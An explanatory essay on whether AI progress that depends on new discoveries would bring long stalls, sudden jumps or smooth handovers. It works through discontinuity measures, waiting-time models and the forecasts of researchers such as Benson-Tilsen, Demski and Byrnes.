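# If AI progress depends on new discoveries, should we expect stalls or sudden jumps?

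## What it means for AI progress to depend on discoveries

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have changed their basic method more than once. For several decades, many built systems out of hand-written rules. A programmer might, for example, ask a doctor how she recognised an infection and write her answer as a series of if-then statements. In deep learning, which took over in the early 2010s, a network of many layers of simple units learns from examples instead, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs are close to the right ones. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are deep-learning networks that learn from very large amounts of text. Hand-written rules, deep learning and LLMs are each a paradigm, a family of methods that produce capability in the same basic way.

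Some researchers expect LLMs to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Others think AGI will require an idea nobody has had yet, but they disagree about how progress would then unfold. Some of them expect a long delay, some expect a delay followed by a leap, and some expect a new method to take over without much of a delay or a leap.

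Paradigms are nested, so "a new paradigm" can mean a modest change or a very large one. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the landmark discoveries as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the network design that LLMs use) in 2017, chatbots tuned on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before they answer in 2024. People who think AGI needs a new paradigm disagree about where it would branch off. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, would keep deep learning and drop LLMs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects a mixture of deep learning and something else. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms with AI in mind, thinks LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human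 writing, and he takes the human cortex as proof that a very different learning algorithm exists.

### Scaling and discovery

Within a paradigm, progress can come from increasing the inputs to training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three: compute (the total arithmetic in the training run), the amount of data, and the size of the model. As these grow, a model's error at predicting text falls regularly enough that a developer can estimate the benefit of doubling the data before paying for a run, which usually costs tens of millions of dollars. Much of this scaling has gone into pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text.

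No such curve shows when someone will discover a new method or how well it will work.

The line between scaling and discovery is blurry because researchers constantly make small improvements to their methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines algorithmic change to include both minor component changes and the move to the transformer, and measures them all by the compute they save. Suppose the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, and the new method needs only C/f(C). Then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 4 means that the new method needs a quarter of the compute.

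The gain is written with a C in brackets because it can depend on the size of the run. A scale-dependent improvement is an algorithmic change whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. For example, the gain might be a factor of 2 in a small experiment and a factor of 20 in a full-sized run, so a researcher who tested the change only on small runs would think it was minor. The same effect can make a years-old idea look like a series of new advances as laboratories apply it in larger and larger runs.

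Effective compute combines scaling and better methods in one number. It is the amount of computation used in training, multiplied by how much more effective better algorithms have made each unit of it. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, define growth in effective compute as how much larger the training run would have to be to match the new model if nobody had improved the algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) adopts this definition in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

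*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), effective training compute rose between 100,000-fold and a million-fold, with better pretraining algorithms contributing a factor of 5 to 50. Dividing the first range by the second leaves about a 20,000-fold increase in raw computation, so most of the gain came from scale. But the split between scale and ideas depends heavily on the starting point. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the calculation leaves out that discovery, without which scaling might have achieved much less.

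A more recent discovery, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), applies after pretraining. A pretrained model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, describes a method in which a correct answer earns a fixed reward, any other answer earns zero, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The checking program replaces the reward model used previously, a second model that learned to score answers from human preferences. The programmer Simon Willison dates the start of the approach to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024 and reports that every notable laboratory had released a reasoning model by the end of 2025 (Willison, *2025*, 2025). Because RLVR builds on a pretrained LLM, it is more naturally seen as a new stage within the LLM paradigm than as a new paradigm.

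RLVR also gives a small, real example of a compute overhang, which is existing computing power that a newly discovered method could use at once. Karpathy (2025), a researcher who helped found OpenAI, describes RLVR as the major new training stage of that year. In a passage that Willison quotes, he adds that it offered so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up" compute laboratories had meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size, but reinforcement-learning runs got much longer. The laboratories could use the method without waiting for new data centres.

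Sources define the term differently. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, uses it much as defined above, for new algorithms that exploit existing hardware far more efficiently than the old ones did. *Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies it to hardware for running systems. If enough of that hardware exists when the software arrives, the first powerful system soon has a great many copies. A contributor to *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposed separating overhangs before AGI from overhangs after it. The distinction between training and running matters because a method could need little computation to run and still take years of computation to train.

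### The dispute over takeoff

The argument about jumps grew out of an older one about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that slightly weaker systems would be transforming the world before the most powerful ones arrived. He proposed testing this claim by whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

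Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of superintelligent AI, answered the essay passage by passage (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that every powerful system will have precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. One of his examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he thinks added very little to existing technology and still broke the trend in Go performance.

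Neither man's argument depended on LLMs reaching a limit. Byrnes added that premise in 2025, when he argued that LLMs will fall short and that their successor could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within about two years.

The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes fast progress from a jump, which breaks with the earlier trend. An economy that doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, is growing extraordinarily fast, but each step follows from the one before.

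### How to measure a stall and a jump

A stall is a period in which the best achievable performance rises far more slowly than its earlier trend. To measure a stall, we need a metric, its earlier rate of improvement and a length of time. If a score used to gain 10 points a year and has gained 1 point a year for the past three, progress has slowed by 90% and the stall has lasted three years. Achievable performance includes unreleased models, so a company that finishes a better model and keeps it in-house has not caused a stall.

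A jump is a single advance equal to years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how to calculate its size in years. If a metric stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and is now 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

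By that standard, a jump in AI counts only if it equals at least ten years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where ratings in 2007 jumped by a little over five years' worth of earlier progress, about half of what the standard requires. Across technology as a whole, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten clear jumps, each worth more than a century of earlier progress, from a search that deliberately targeted abrupt cases.

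Greenblatt uses a lower bar. In a reply to Byrnes, he counted a jump as huge if it equaled at least two years of overall AI progress, which he put at perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. That implies 20-fold growth a year. His Redwood Research post gives about 15-fold growth a year, or 225-fold over two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives more than 10-fold a year for pretraining alone, or more than 100-fold over two years. The two-year estimates differ by a factor of four, but all are in the hundreds. At 15-fold growth a year, AI Impacts' ten-year bar would require an increase of more than 500 billion times.

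Greenblatt guesses, with what he calls huge error bars, that each tenfold increase in effective compute moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations within a human profession, while also making it faster and cheaper to run. On that guess, a 400-fold increase would move a model up by slightly over three standard deviations. In a profession of two million people, that would take it from the median to around 2,700th place.

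He also warns that the conversion may mean little if current methods have qualitative limits. If LLMs cannot do some task at any scale, then no increase in effective compute is equivalent to discovering a method that can, and we can measure the discovery's effect only by performance on the task itself.

Even without such limits, whether progress seems to jump can depend on the metric. In AI Impacts' example, a new cotton gin might change the amount of cotton ginned per minute, the cost, the quality or the number of injuries to workers, and a jump in one of these need not appear in the others. The group also excludes metrics that start from zero. The number of AGI systems in the world, for example, will one day go from zero to one. That counts as infinitely many years of progress on this metric, but it doesn't measure how capable the system is.

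### Four paths after a method runs out

Imagine an index of AI performance that stands at 100 and gains 10 points a year. After year 2, the current method stops improving. The table shows four things that could happen next. The numbers are invented, and the stalls are completely flat to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
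| Old trend, continued | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
| Lasting stall | 100 | 110 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Stall, then catch-up | 100 | 110 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
| Stall, then overshoot | 100 | 110 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 200 | 210 | 220 |
| Handover | 100 | 110 | 120 | 128 | 139 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |

In a lasting stall, the discovery does not come, or comes too late to matter for plans covering the period. In a catch-up, a jump returns performance to the old trend. Here a new method adds 40 points in year 6, equal to four years of progress at the old rate, which brings the index back to that trend. In an overshoot, the jump carries performance well above the old trend. If the new method adds 80 points instead, the index ends up four years ahead of the trend. In a handover, the paradigm changes but overall progress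 continues at about the old rate, so someone who watched only the index might never notice the change.

AI Impacts' measure gives the two jumps different scores. Counting from the last record in year 2, the catch-up delivers four years of progress in four years, so its discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts says explicitly that a century without progress, followed by all of that century's expected gains at once, does not count as a discontinuity. The overshoot delivers eight years of progress in four years, so its discontinuity is four years. The measure is reasonable for a historian asking whether a technology ended up ahead of its trend, but people living through year 6 would still experience four years of change at once in a catch-up.

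The score also depends on which trend the analyst takes as the old one. By year 5 the index has gained 20 points in five years, and the analyst might well conclude that its true rate was 4 points a year all along. Measured from year 5 at that rate, the catch-up is ten years of progress in one year, so it counts as a nine-year discontinuity instead of none. AI Impacts leaves the choice of trend to the researcher's judgement and notes that a few slow years can make an earlier steep stretch look like noise.

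How long a discovery takes and how much it changes are separate quantities, so a record of slow discovery is no reason to expect a large jump, or vice versa. The three stalled rows of the table are identical in years 3, 4 and 5, so an observer in year 5 could not tell from the index which path they were on. The wait is the same before the catch-up and the overshoot. The 80-point method could also have arrived in year 3, causing a jump with hardly any stall before it. Evidence about the wait comes from how often a field has found new methods and how many people are looking for them, while evidence about the size of the jump comes from how much such methods changed performance when they arrived.

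People often confuse the size of a step in AI progress with its timing. An Astral Codex Ten post opens with the popular argument that LLMs can never be AGI, so a new paradigm is necessary, so AGI is too far off to worry about. The last step needs an estimate of how long new paradigms take, which the argument doesn't include. Others make what AI Impacts calls the "one algorithm" argument, that if intelligence is conceptually simple, a few insights will unlock it and each will bring huge progress. AI Impacts finds this weak because society has invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities have been rare. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only show that the steps will be large, not when they will happen.

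Compute overhang is the only way a longer stall could make the next jump larger. If laboratories keep buying chips during a stall, a method that arrives in year 6 has more hardware to run on than it would have had in year 3, so the jump may be larger. But this holds only if the new method can use those chips. A method that needed different hardware, or data nobody had collected, would gain little from even a long wait.

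## The case for long waits and slower progress

In a 2016 review of early AI forecasts, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy cites a claim that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1972, when he was arguing for the project's military funding, he thought the field still lacked at least one "major stroke of genius", and possibly several. He put human-level AI between five and five hundred years away.

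Three decades later, McCarthy (2004) repeated the same range in the slides for a talk, where he also denied that a thousandfold gain in computer speed, or bigger neural networks, would be enough. McCarthy (2007) explained in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would succeed. He thought computers had been fast enough thirty years earlier, if only people had known how to program them.

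McCarthy concluded that the date is unpredictable. Others start from the same premise and make the stronger claim that the date is far off.

### Why the missing ideas might take a long time

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defends the stronger claim in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He expects people to build AGI by combining significant ideas about intelligence, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent (the usual procedure for training neural networks). He thinks such ideas depend heavily on a few exceptional thinkers, and that there are "sequential bottlenecks between many insights". A researcher often cannot see the next problem clearly until someone has solved the previous one. Benson-Tilsen believes, though not very strongly, that some of the necessary ideas are still missing.

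In 2023 he forecast a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% chance over the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. He considers these numbers little better than guesses.

An obvious objection is that AI now has far more money than it used to. Carl Shulman, whom Benson-Tilsen quotes, argued that computing power for AI was growing four times as fast as it had for most of the field's history. So in his view, researchers were moving quickly through the range of resources that AGI might require, and the chance of success in any one year was unusually high. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning only if every necessary input is growing, and he thinks one of them, original thought about intelligence, is growing much more slowly than the supply of chips. Many of the new researchers work on scaling or varying existing methods, and their ideas tend to be similar.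 Even many original thinkers would do little to speed up discoveries that have to happen in order.

With enough computing power, a laboratory might be able to do without the ideas by simulating evolution on a huge scale until intelligence appears. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees that this would work eventually, but he expects the first attempts to produce almost nothing. Designing a simulated world in which intelligence can evolve is itself a hard conceptual problem. Evolution also seems to need many steps that must happen in sequence, so extra chips could not run them all at once.

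He also thinks people undercount the missing ideas. He often hears that AI needs just one more ingredient, such as memory, continual learning or self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. When someone publishes a working version of that ingredient, the last obstacle appears to be gone, even if the version supplies only part of what is needed. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that uses self-play, has only a thin version of what children do when they play, and it may lack what makes play so powerful. One missing ingredient can therefore require several discoveries.

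The success of scaling fits what Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called the bitter lesson of AI's history: general methods that use more and more computation beat systems that rely on human knowledge of a particular task. Benson-Tilsen points out that someone still has to invent the general methods, so the lesson doesn't imply that only computation matters, as some people infer.

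His evidence that something is missing comes mostly from how LLMs learn. They need far more data than a person does to learn a concept, and in 2023 he thought they could not rework their concepts to fit unfamiliar situations. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a later written debate with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, he adds that evolution found the algorithms behind the human mind through a very long and varied search with rich feedback, whereas people have come up with few comparable ideas.

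Demski agreed that LLMs needed a lot of data and were weak on novel problems, but he doubted that these faults were fundamental. He cited the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Entrants reached about the level of GPT-2 by adjusting the network design and training on the same data more times. This weakens the case that deep learning inherently needs enormous amounts of data, although GPT-2 is far from AGI.

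Some examples in the debate involve models that have since been replaced, but the broader disagreement continues. Wiblin (2026) reviews the year's evidence on when AGI might arrive and finds recent progress impressive but less decisive than it first looks. He counts the gap between AI performance on clean, well-specified tasks and on messy real-world work among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. This gap might mean that AI needs a new idea, or only that training has not yet covered enough messy work.

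### A model of the wait

As a simple model, suppose AGI requires one more discovery, and such discoveries arrive at random, on average once every ten years. The chance of making the discovery within the next year is then always about 9.5%, however long people have been looking.

The probability that the field goes more than *t* years without a discovery is e^(−t/10). For 20 years this is e^(−2), or 14%. The chance of a wait under 3 years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. The median wait is the *t* at which e^(−t/10) equals one half, which is 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 years. The mean is higher, at ten years, because a few very long waits raise it.

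Now suppose three discoveries are missing, and nobody can start on the second until someone has made the first, or on the third until someone has made the second. Each takes ten years on average, so the mean total wait is 30 years. The wait exceeds *t* years if the field has made zero, one or two discoveries by then. The probability of that is

e^(−t/10) × [1 + t/10 + (t/10)²/2].

At 20 years this is 0.135 × (1 + 2 + 2), or 68%. At 10 years it is 0.368 × 2.5, or 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of finding all three within the decade. The total wait follows an Erlang distribution. The table gives results for different numbers of missing ideas, all at an average rate of one discovery per ten years.

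| Missing ideas | Mean wait (years) | Median wait (years) | Chance within 10 years | Chance of over 20 years | Middle 90% of waits (years) | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.9 | 63% | 14% | 0.5 to 30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16.8 | 26% | 41% | 3.6 to 47 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 30 | 26.7 | 8% | 68% | 8 to 63 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 90 | 86.7 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 47 to 144 | 0.33 |

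When more ideas are missing, the expected wait is longer but more predictable in proportion to its length, because short and long waits for individual discoveries partly cancel out. For *n* discoveries, the mean wait is 10 × n years and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 10 × √n years, so the spread divided by the mean is 1/√n. The upper end of the middle 90% of waits is almost sixty times the lower end when one idea is missing, but only about three times when nine are missing.

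McCarthy's upper figure was a hundred times his lower one. A range that wide suggests he did not know how many ideas were missing, or how fast they would come. Someone who believed that many were missing, and knew roughly how often such ideas arrive, would have given a much narrower range.

Much of the delay comes from having to make the discoveries in order. If researchers could look for all three ideas at once, with each still taking ten years on average, the mean wait would drop from 30 years to about 18, and the chance of finding all three within ten years would rise from 8% to 25%.

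The wait also depends on how much extra researchers speed up discovery. If doubling their number doubled the rate of discovery, the ten-year chance of finding three ideas in sequence would rise from 8% to 32%, but Benson-Tilsen expects a much smaller gain.

### When nobody knows the rate

The calculations so far assume a known rate of discovery, but nobody knows the rate. Suppose the average wait for a discovery is equally likely to be 2 years or 18. The mean wait is still ten years, but the chance of waiting more than fifty years rises from 0.7% to 3.1%. This is the fat tail that people who expect long waits have in mind. The chance of waiting less than three years also rises, from 26% to 47%, and the median wait falls from 6.9 years to 3.5.

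Uncertainty about how fast discoveries come is a reason to take both very long and very short waits more seriously, so it does not by itself justify expecting a long wait.

When the rate of discovery is unknown, a long wait also suggests that the rate is slow. If we knew the rate, ten years without a discovery would not change our forecast for the next ten. In the example, they would raise the probability of the slow rate from 50% to about 99%, and the expected remaining wait from 10 years to nearly 18. The Lindy estimate, which assumes that a search will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, relies on similar reasoning.

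Benson-Tilsen suggests building a forecast in much this way. He would start with a mixture of Erlang distributions, because the number of missing insights is unknown, and then stretch it according to how many people do original AI research over time. He did not calculate one, but if three ideas are missing and one is found about every 19 years, the median is about 2075, which matches his. The chance in the first 12 or 13 years is then roughly 3%, the bottom of his range, and the chance over the following 45 years is about 54%, more than his 40–45%. He puts more weight on very late dates, partly because civilisation might collapse and partly because AGI might be extremely hard.

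### Slower, or only less predictable?

Suppose that AI needs a new idea every five years on average to stay on its present trend, and that ideas arrive at that rate. Over twenty years, an average of four would arrive, with a 24% chance of two or fewer and a 21% chance of six or more. Progress would be uneven and hard to forecast, with some long gaps, but on average it would be no slower than before.

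Progress will be slower on average only if ideas arrive less often than the trend requires. If the trend requires one every five years but they come every ten on average, the expected number in twenty years is two, and the chance of getting the required four or more is 14%. Dependence on discoveries does not by itself imply this lower rate. The present trend already includes discoveries, such as the transformer and RLVR, so extending it assumes that more will come.

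McCarthy never added this premise. He said in 1972 that human-level AI might come only a few years after the stroke of genius, and his lower figure of five years allowed for that insight to come soon.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that current systems lack abilities they would need to do most jobs, such as learning from daily experience in a particular workplace. He still expects true AGI within "the next decade or two".

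Benson-Tilsen expects a low rate of discovery because few people do the necessary kind of thinking, the insights must come in order, and commercial success has drawn researchers toward methods that already work. These claims about how research works are plausible, but he has no count of past discoveries from which to calculate a rate.

Demski proposed a much higher rate. He pointed to two big changes of direction at the leading laboratories within about four years: they added training on human feedback in 2022 and RLVR in 2024. He argued that each change raised the limit on what models could do. A model that only imitates human writing is limited to what people can write down in quantity. Training on feedback moves the limit to what people can recognise as a good answer, and RLVR's automatic checking removes the need for human judgement on some tasks.

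Two changes in four years is one every two years. At that rate, if AGI required only three more such changes, the mean wait would be six years and the chance of finding all three within ten years would be 88%. At Benson-Tilsen's implied rate of one every 19 years, the ten-year chance would be under 2%.

Demski and Benson-Tilsen may be counting different kinds of discovery. Both of Demski's examples kept the pretrained LLM and added a stage of training, whereas Benson-Tilsen has in mind ideas closer in importance to gradient descent. Laboratories could keep making smaller discoveries every two years without getting any closer to one that important. Demski's rate is therefore good evidence about progress toward AGI only if a series of additions to LLMs would be enough to reach it.

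Someone who attended a live discussion between them raised the related objection that however many flaws in LLMs Demski could suggest fixes for, there would be others nobody had noticed. Demski answered that developers can try again after each failure, so they don't have to foresee every flaw. They also don't have to fix them all. If AI systems become good enough at AI research, they can help find the remaining ideas and speed up discovery. An estimate of the wait based on how fast people make discoveries would then be too long.

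### From obscure papers to AGI in seven years

People also disagree about how long it would take to develop the right idea once someone has it. In October 2025 Byrnes discussed this with a sceptic who had put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%. The sceptic believed that LLMs would not become AGI and that nobody could know how long it would take to find a better paradigm. Even if someone found one soon, the sceptic thought the paradigm was extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

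Byrnes also thinks that LLMs will fall short, so he objected only to the last step. He asked the sceptic to imagine being told in 2018 about an approach that consisted of little more than a paper or two. Within seven years, the sceptic would be told, companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, some 40,000 papers would be published about it, and systems would go from failing an eighth-grade science test to solving new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Almost anyone would have called this extremely unlikely, but it happened with LLMs. Byrnes thought it would be more sensible to start from a 50% chance that the next paradigm takes seven years or less. A new method today would also have more computing power, better software and more experienced engineers behind it than LLMs had in 2018.

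The sceptic replied that LLMs had not become AGI, so they were not an example of a paradigm that reached it in seven years. If LLMs did lead to AGI, the usual short forecasts of another two to seven years implied a total of nine to fourteen. Other starting points gave longer intervals. The sceptic dated backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a neural network, to 1970 and the image-recognition network AlexNet to 2011, a gap of 41 years. LeCun published his plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said in 2024 that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much more.

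The sceptic also thought that researchers with unconventional ideas had trouble getting funding. Another participant doubted that software built for deep learning would help much with a very different method.

Byrnes then asked how the sceptic could call seven years extremely unlikely while also maintaining that nobody could know how long a new paradigm would take. The sceptic conceded that the claim rested on an intuition from watching AI progress. Byrnes said he would not have bothered to object to an estimate of less than 20%.

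I'm inclined to think neither side's examples settle much.

LLMs show how far a method can advance in seven years, but they don't show that the next method will reach AGI in that time. The 41 years to AlexNet show that a good idea can take decades to succeed, though far fewer people and far less computing power were available to develop it then.

Much of the disagreement was about when to start counting. The sceptic counted from when someone first conceives the paradigm. Byrnes agreed that getting from a method's first obscure paper to superintelligence takes much longer than seven years, but his claim was about the time after its last obscure paper, when the results become too impressive to ignore. He suggested that the right paradigm might already be ten years old, and that its researchers might have done much of the work before anyone else noticed.

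If nobody has found the paradigm yet, the waiting-time model gives about a 15% chance of AGI within seven years. This assumes that such discoveries come once every ten years on average and that development afterwards also takes a random amount of time, with Byrnes's even odds of seven years or less. If the paradigm already exists in an obscure paper, only development remains and the chance is 50%. Both figures are far above the sceptic's 0.1%, but the first still leaves an 85% chance that AGI takes longer than seven years.

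## The case for a stall that ends in a jump

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a new paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. He won't rule out 2030, given how fast LLMs developed after 2018, but he thinks it could easily take until 2050.

Unlike people who expect slow progress, he thinks the wait will end in a leap from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence within about two years. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He has separate reasons for expecting a long wait and for expecting a jump.

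### A simple core of intelligence

No AI system in mid-2025 could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Byrnes thinks LLMs will never be able to, however much developers enlarge or retrain them. He believes there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered, and that developers are making up for its absence with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

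Byrnes's evidence that the core exists is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer sheet, has about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each, and he thinks it runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome, and they changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that one brain design invented farming, science and computers. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Byrnes points out that if one were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that does everything the cortex does.

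The brain shows that some learning algorithm reaches human generality, but not that people will find the algorithm soon or that a half-finished version would be useless.

One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes concedes that profitable breakthroughs seldom sit undiscovered for years, but he gives a few examples that did, such as wheels on suitcases. He also cites causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework. These examples show that a simple idea can be hard to find, though wheeled suitcases are weak evidence that a discovery can transform the world.

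Byrnes expects this discovery to cause a sudden jump because it would apply to many fields. A person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot without a research project, and gets much better at it within hours. An AI with the same learning ability could take up industrial design or robotics without anyone developing a special version for the job. Its abilities would therefore improve in many fields at about the same time.

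### Little computation and little engineering

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch and then run it at human speed. He puts the training computation at less than a thousandth of what developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so his figure is at most 2 × 10²². One commenter on the essay estimated that a human lifetime of thinking equals roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, and that this much computation cost about $200,000 at the time. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost around $13,000, which tens of thousands of groups could afford.

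He doesn't defend this estimate in the essay. It comes from his views about what the brain computes, which other researchers dispute.

He also thinks that once the method is doing anything that looks like a step toward AGI, superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. The upper end is equivalent to fifteen people working for two years. He says the same stage takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence.

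The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. Imitating human writing makes LLMs useful early, but Byrnes thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. He expects the new method to work more like AlphaZero, which started from nothing. Such a system has to reach human-level understanding before it can do anything that LLMs can't. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence, such as failing to master language, would already have kept it from reaching that level. After that, developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, make copies and let the copies share what they learn.

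Byrnes expects a full training run to take a couple of weeks, so thirty person-years of work need not take long. His upper estimate for the whole gap is two years. At the lower end, the method might go from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week, in a single training run.

This argument doesn't depend on AI systems improving themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Many people expect a fast takeoff because AI systems will take over AI research and multiply the effort. Byrnes instead expects the difficulty to fall. If it falls to a hundredth while the effort stays constant, progress becomes a hundred times as fast.

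### What Byrnes said in 2026

In February 2026, Byrnes discussed the latest LLMs with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He admitted that LLMs had become more powerful than he would have guessed beforehand if forced to, and he gave up his earlier prediction that they would "plateau". He compared them to chess programs, which are still getting better at chess, and said LLMs may keep getting better at many things without ever gaining certain abilities that people have.

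The main ability he has in mind is building new ideas on other new ideas for years. He imagined sealing millions of LLMs in a virtual world for thousands of years with no new training data, and he doesn't think they would develop science and technology from scratch, as people did. An LLM can hold a new idea in its context window, the text it is working with, but its deeper knowledge is in the network's internal numbers, which stay fixed after training.

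As a fix, Shapira suggested having another program take notes on what the AI has done and start a new training run every few days. Byrnes doubts that LLMs can keep adding good new knowledge this way without limit. But he said that if someone did get it to work, the result would be more ruthless and alien than today's LLMs. So he allows that the dangerous system might grow out of an LLM, which makes the line between the old and new paradigms less sharp than his essay suggests.

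Later that year, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he estimated that even if RLVR takes half of the training computation, it may supply only 0.01% of the information a model learns. In the comments, he repeated that people can figure things out in a way that LLMs never will. He also said he finds it hard to turn this into concrete predictions about what future LLMs will fail to do. His position is therefore difficult to test, because a run of LLM successes wouldn't refute it and a run of failures would do little to confirm the jump.

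### Ruthenis's forecast

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a similar forecast in *A Bear Case* (2025). He expected larger LLMs to keep improving on benchmarks while their gains in general ability shrank. Reinforcement learning would make them reliable at particular tasks, mostly ones whose answers are easy to check. In the 2030s they would be useful tools throughout the economy, but not AGI.

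Then, at some unknown point, someone would find a different approach. Ruthenis thought this would probably happen in the 2030s, though it could happen "tomorrow". The approach might be a small change to LLMs or something entirely new, and it might come from a large laboratory or a start-up. He expected everyone to die within a year of the discovery unless something intervened, but he gave no detailed argument for the one-year figure. He roughly guessed that the total time would be 5 to 15 years, because he thought few major insights were still missing.

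Ruthenis has not revised the post, but he did write that his other predictions might no longer hold if LLMs solved mathematics. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians were studying new results that LLMs had produced, including one on the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing geometry problem that Byrnes mentions. These results are well short of solving mathematics, but they are progress toward the condition Ruthenis described.

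Ruthenis's description of software agents has dated faster. In March 2025 he wrote that they broke down once a program became complex enough. Eleven months later Shapira, a career software engineer, said agents took half an hour to finish jobs that would have taken him a whole weekend. So Ruthenis's case for a stall is weaker than when he made it, but his case for a jump is unaffected because it concerns a method nobody has found.

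Ruthenis and Byrnes expect a stall in general ability, but not in every measure of AI performance. Rising benchmark scores might make the stall hard to see.

### When a system needs every part

A long wait could end in a jump if the new system needs several components and does almost nothing until it has them all.

A system might have ten parts, each with a quality between 0 and 1. If each part is useful by itself, overall performance might be the average of the ten qualities. If the system needs every part, their product is a better measure. The table shows what happens when researchers improve all ten parts together.

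| Quality of each part | Performance if parts help separately | Performance if all are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% |

When all ten parts are needed, raising the quality of each from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than three percentage points to the product, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55. Researchers could therefore improve the parts steadily for years while the product barely changes. If one part is missing, its quality is zero and so is the product, even if the other nine are perfect.

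Byrnes uses the same arithmetic to explain some of RLVR's success. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of solving it. If training raises that 10% to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. It seems to have gained a new ability, although it could already do each step occasionally.

In the earlier model with three missing ideas, performance rises at around years 10, 20 and 30 if each idea helps by itself. If the system needs all three, performance does not visibly improve until the last one arrives. The size of the jump then depends on what the finished system can do.

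But a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that intelligence probably doesn't work like this, because evolution found the brain's algorithm through small changes that each had to be useful. If the algorithm contains, say, twenty innovations, a system with only some of them should still be useful, though it might be only as capable as an unskilled worker, or very expensive to run.

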